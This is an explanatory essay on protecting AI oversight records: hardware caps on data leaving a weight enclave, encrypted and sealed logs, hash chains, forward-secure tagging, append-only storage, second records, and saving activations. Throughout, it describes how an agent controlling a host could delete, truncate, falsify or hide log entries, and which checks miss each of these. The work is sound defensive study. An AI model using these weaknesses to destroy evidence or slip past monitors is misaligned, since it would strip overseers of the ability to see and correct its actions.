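The developer can use compression too. Text usually compresses much better than weights, so compressing the answers before they leave allows a lower limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes placing a weaker model between the most capable model and the outside world. The weaker model would write the full answers and ask the stronger one only short questions, whose answers might take just a few bits each.

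The limit has to hold even if an agent controls the servers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), guidance for highly secure AI facilities, therefore calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave a "weight enclave", the protected zone that contains the weights. This limit would still apply if an attacker got past the other controls and nobody detected the theft. *AI Security Priorities* proposes using mathematical proof to guarantee similar limits for particular machines, programs or agents.

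Agents make it harder to keep the cap low. A chatbot sends out only text, but an agent may need to move large datasets or files of code. Under the standard, developers need other controls if the outputs are not much smaller than the weights. The standard also suggests moving systems that exchange a lot of data into the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. This keeps the cap low but puts more software, and possibly the agent's own workspace, on the same side of the boundary as the weights.

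## Would it protect logs and recorded activations?

Encrypted computing could stop an intruder from reading a log, but not from destroying it, which is the greater worry with logs.

To be useful, a log has to be:

- complete, with an entry for every relevant event;
- unaltered since the system wrote it;
- still there when investigators want it;
- readable by the people who oversee the system.

### What encrypted computing offers

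If a logging program runs on Breuer's processor and the overseers keep the key on another computer, an agent that takes over the host would find only ciphertext in the log. The overseers could still decrypt it.

Protection against changes is weaker. The agent couldn't turn a record of a stolen file into a record of a harmless one, except by luck, but it could overwrite the entry with zeros or other ciphertext. Breuer's security claim doesn't cover this kind of damage, though it is enough to destroy evidence.

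Hiding memory addresses doesn't protect logs, because the agent can wipe all of memory without knowing where the log is. Logs also usually end up on disk, which hidden memory addresses don't cover.

The processor also can't ensure that a log is complete, because the program can record only the events that reach it, and a compromised host could stop reporting them. A logging program has to accept new events for as long as the system runs, and Breuer's security analysis doesn't cover programs that do this.

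### Who holds the key?

One of Breuer's examples is a film studio that renders its animation in a server farm, where the staff might pirate the film. The studio is the user and the staff are the operator. The arrangement works because, Breuer writes, "an honest operator should not care what user data means".

AI oversight can reverse these roles, because the people who run the machine often need to find out what the AI is doing. Suppose an agent compiled its own program and uploaded its own key to an encrypted processor. The overseers would have full privileges but see only instructions and ciphertext. They could stop the program, but they couldn't read its data to find out whether the agent was analysing sales figures or planning a break-in.

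| Who holds the key | Who can read the records | Who can't |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers, on a separate computer | The overseers | An agent that controls the host |
| The AI workload | The AI workload | The overseers, even with full privileges |
| A customer | The customer | The developer and the cloud company |

Confidential computing can produce something like the last row of the table. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the customer controls which records the service keeps and for how long, and the model provider is not trusted with operational logs. That protects the customer's privacy, but a developer looking for misuse across many customers would depend on each of them to share their logs.

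### Sealed logs

Sealing means storing data so that only approved software on approved hardware can decrypt it. Omega, which runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, does something close to this. It records each agent's model requests, tool calls and messages, along with the policy decisions about them, and encrypts every entry before writing it to ordinary storage that the cloud company controls.

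The cloud company could still restore an old copy of an encrypted log. Omega therefore numbers the entries with a trusted counter that only goes up. If the counter has reached 500 and the restored log ends at entry 430, the software can detect that 70 entries are missing. It can't recover them, and Bodea and colleagues exclude attacks that only deny service from the threats they consider.

In tests of the prototype, each step of an agent's work took on average 7 per cent longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much of the delay came from logging. The prototype lacked the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to keep agents away from the software that writes the log.

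Sealing can make a log harder to read for overseers too. If the approved software or hardware is no longer available, they need another way to get the key.

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain uses the same kind of fingerprint as attestation, also called a hash. The logging program computes each one from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping. With invented fingerprints:

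```
entry                      computed from         fingerprint
1  opened budget.xls       entry 1               a41c
2  emailed budget.xls      a41c and entry 2      7be0
3  deleted budget.xls      7be0 and entry 3      d953
```

Suppose an agent changes entry 2 to "printed budget.xls". An overseer who recomputes the entry's fingerprint gets 20f6 instead of 7be0. If the agent also replaces the stored 7be0 with 20f6, entry 3's fingerprint, d953, no longer matches, because it was computed using 7be0. If the agent recomputes that fingerprint too, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in e617 instead of d953. Only someone who kept a copy of d953 elsewhere can then detect the change.

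Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own, and nothing in them shows that there was a third. To detect the deletion, an overseer would need an outside copy of d953, or at least a reliable count of the entries.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine. The system has a command that returns the latest fingerprint so that operators can store it elsewhere. How often they should do this depends on how much history they are willing to lose. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests saving the fingerprint after every privileged action in high-risk settings, but only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

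### Keys that an intruder can't work back from

Some machines can contact a trusted computer only occasionally. For these, Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed adding a tag to each entry, computed from its fingerprint and a secret key. The machine changes the key after every entry:

```
tag entry 1 with key 1      key 2 = hash of key 1      erase key 1
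tag entry 2 with key 2      key 3 = hash of key 2      erase key 2
tag entry 3 with key 3      key 4 = hash of key 3      erase key 3
```

An intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds only key 4. Hash functions are impractical to reverse, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or forge tags for the first three entries. This protection of earlier entries is called forward security. The trusted computer has key 1 and can calculate all the others.

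The machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's tagging key. An intruder therefore can't read the old entries, and overseers can let an auditor read selected ones without being able to change them. This gives past entries the secrecy that encrypted computing would offer, but on ordinary hardware.

It does nothing for later entries. As Schneier and Kelsey point out, a machine under an attacker's control will write whatever the attacker wants.

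Bellare and Yee developed related methods in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), whose first version also dates from 1998. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining the kind of forward security that a log needs, but argue that neither pair's scheme reliably detects the deletion of a log's last entries. If the intruder deletes entry 3 and the log ends at entry 2, the trusted computer receives two valid entries and nothing to show that a third existed.

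Schneier and Kelsey said that the trusted computer would notice missing entries the next time the machines were in contact, which is true if the intruder deletes entry 3 and carries on with key 4, because no entry then has a tag made with key 3. But if the log just stops, the machine may appear to have been idle. Writing an entry at regular intervals would make the missing entries detectable, although Ma and Tsudik note that this is awkward for logs whose events come at irregular times.

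They solve this by merging all the tags into one signature and erasing the separate tags. An intruder who deletes entry 3 can't remove its contribution from the signature, so the remaining entries fail the check. The intruder could still discard the whole log and start another, so the system also needs a way to establish when each log began and ended.

### Storage that nobody can rewrite

Cryptography can reveal that log entries are missing, but it can't prevent anyone from deleting them. Schneier and Kelsey say preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also note that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer can simply send each entry there as it occurs.

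The modern equivalents include cloud storage that prevents files from being overwritten or deleted for a set period, and public logs that anyone can check for rewriting, such as those that record website security certificates. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for a log of 80 million events. It also cites a design that built append-only memory into trusted hardware, with an overhead of about 4 per cent in a system of replicated servers.

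Someone still has to run the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the same organization runs both the agents and the append-only log, outsiders still have to trust that organization. For containment, it matters more whether an agent that takes over one machine can also get administrator access to the storage. If it can, a setting that an administrator can turn off offers little protection.

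### What it costs to record an agent

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured the overhead of combining several of these methods. Its system records what the agent proposed to do, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It puts these events in a hash chain, computes a combined fingerprint for every 100 events, and publishes each fingerprint on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain.

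| Method | Typical time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logging | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Structured events with a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| The full system | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes |

The differences are tiny compared with the time most tool calls take. When the system prepares and signs a fingerprint for publication, the slowest 1 per cent of events take about 30 milliseconds, but it can do this work in the background. Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30. At one event a second, an intruder could tamper with up to 100 seconds of history before the system published the next fingerprint.

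In tests of edited and deleted entries, the hash chain alone detected tampering at nine of ten positions in the log. It always missed tampering with the last entry, as expected from the three-entry example. The full system detected every change, as well as attempts to present a different version of the log. The tests used mostly synthetic workloads.

The structured format also made the log easier to use. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 results, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only that one.

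Keeping records for a long time can conflict with deleting personal data. *aiAuthZ* chains fingerprints of the sensitive contents instead of the contents themselves, so the operator can erase the contents later and still verify the chain.

### A valid chain can contain false entries

A hash chain shows that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents. The software that runs an agent's tool calls usually also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one such program, then made it leave a model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

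They also kept a second record, outside the program's control, of all messages to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Logs can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with the software. In 19 of 28 runs without tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, failed to record some of the model's tool calls. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

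Reading the log more carefully is not a good substitute for a second record. Of three AI models, one caught 85 per cent of altered logs but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of genuine ones. The other two caught about half of the altered logs.

The second record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, although the researchers' way of storing it took 2.78 times. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the study is weaker evidence about agents that run for days. The method also depends on keeping the agent's software away from the second record. The researchers blocked every network route except one through their recorder. They also compared the record with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched exactly.

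*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a proof of why a second record matters. An agent could send two approved emails and log both, or it could also send a third, unapproved email and leave that one out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, so no signature or hash chain on it can show which one happened. A mail server that every email must pass through can supply the missing evidence, provided someone other than the agent controls it.

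The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

Protected hardware could make it harder to bypass the recorder unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, sending every tool call through a program inside a trusted execution environment. Attestation would then show that this program was the approved version.

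### Recorded activations

Overseers have no activations to protect unless the inference program saves them, and agent logs usually don't include them. The Flight Recorder captures tool calls and Omega logs requests to the model, but neither records the model's internal calculations.

Saving every layer's output would take a lot of space. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 262,144 bytes per token, as much as 512 events in the Flight Recorder. A service that processed 10,000 tokens a second would produce about 226 terabytes a day, and larger models would produce more. Overseers would probably have to save only certain layers or suspicious conversations.

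Breuer's processor would make recorded activations harder to store and interpret. Each number would take up eight times as much space, and overseers would need both the key and the random offsets to interpret it. Monitoring software that looks for signs of deception in a model's activations couldn't use the encrypted numbers directly.

On a protected accelerator such as the H100, overseers who control only the host can't read the activations. The monitoring software would have to be part of the approved inference program or receive the activations from it. Attestation could then show that the server is running the version of the program that saves or checks them.

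Once the program has saved the activations, the methods for ordinary logs apply. It can store the large files separately and add their fingerprints to a hash chain, so overseers can delete old files without breaking the chain. Access should be limited, because activations come from users' text and may reveal some of it.

Overseers can check saved activations by running the model again, which isn't possible for most logged events. They need the same model and the exact text it processed. Small rounding differences between runs may keep the numbers from matching exactly, so overseers would need to compare the values themselves and not just their hashes.
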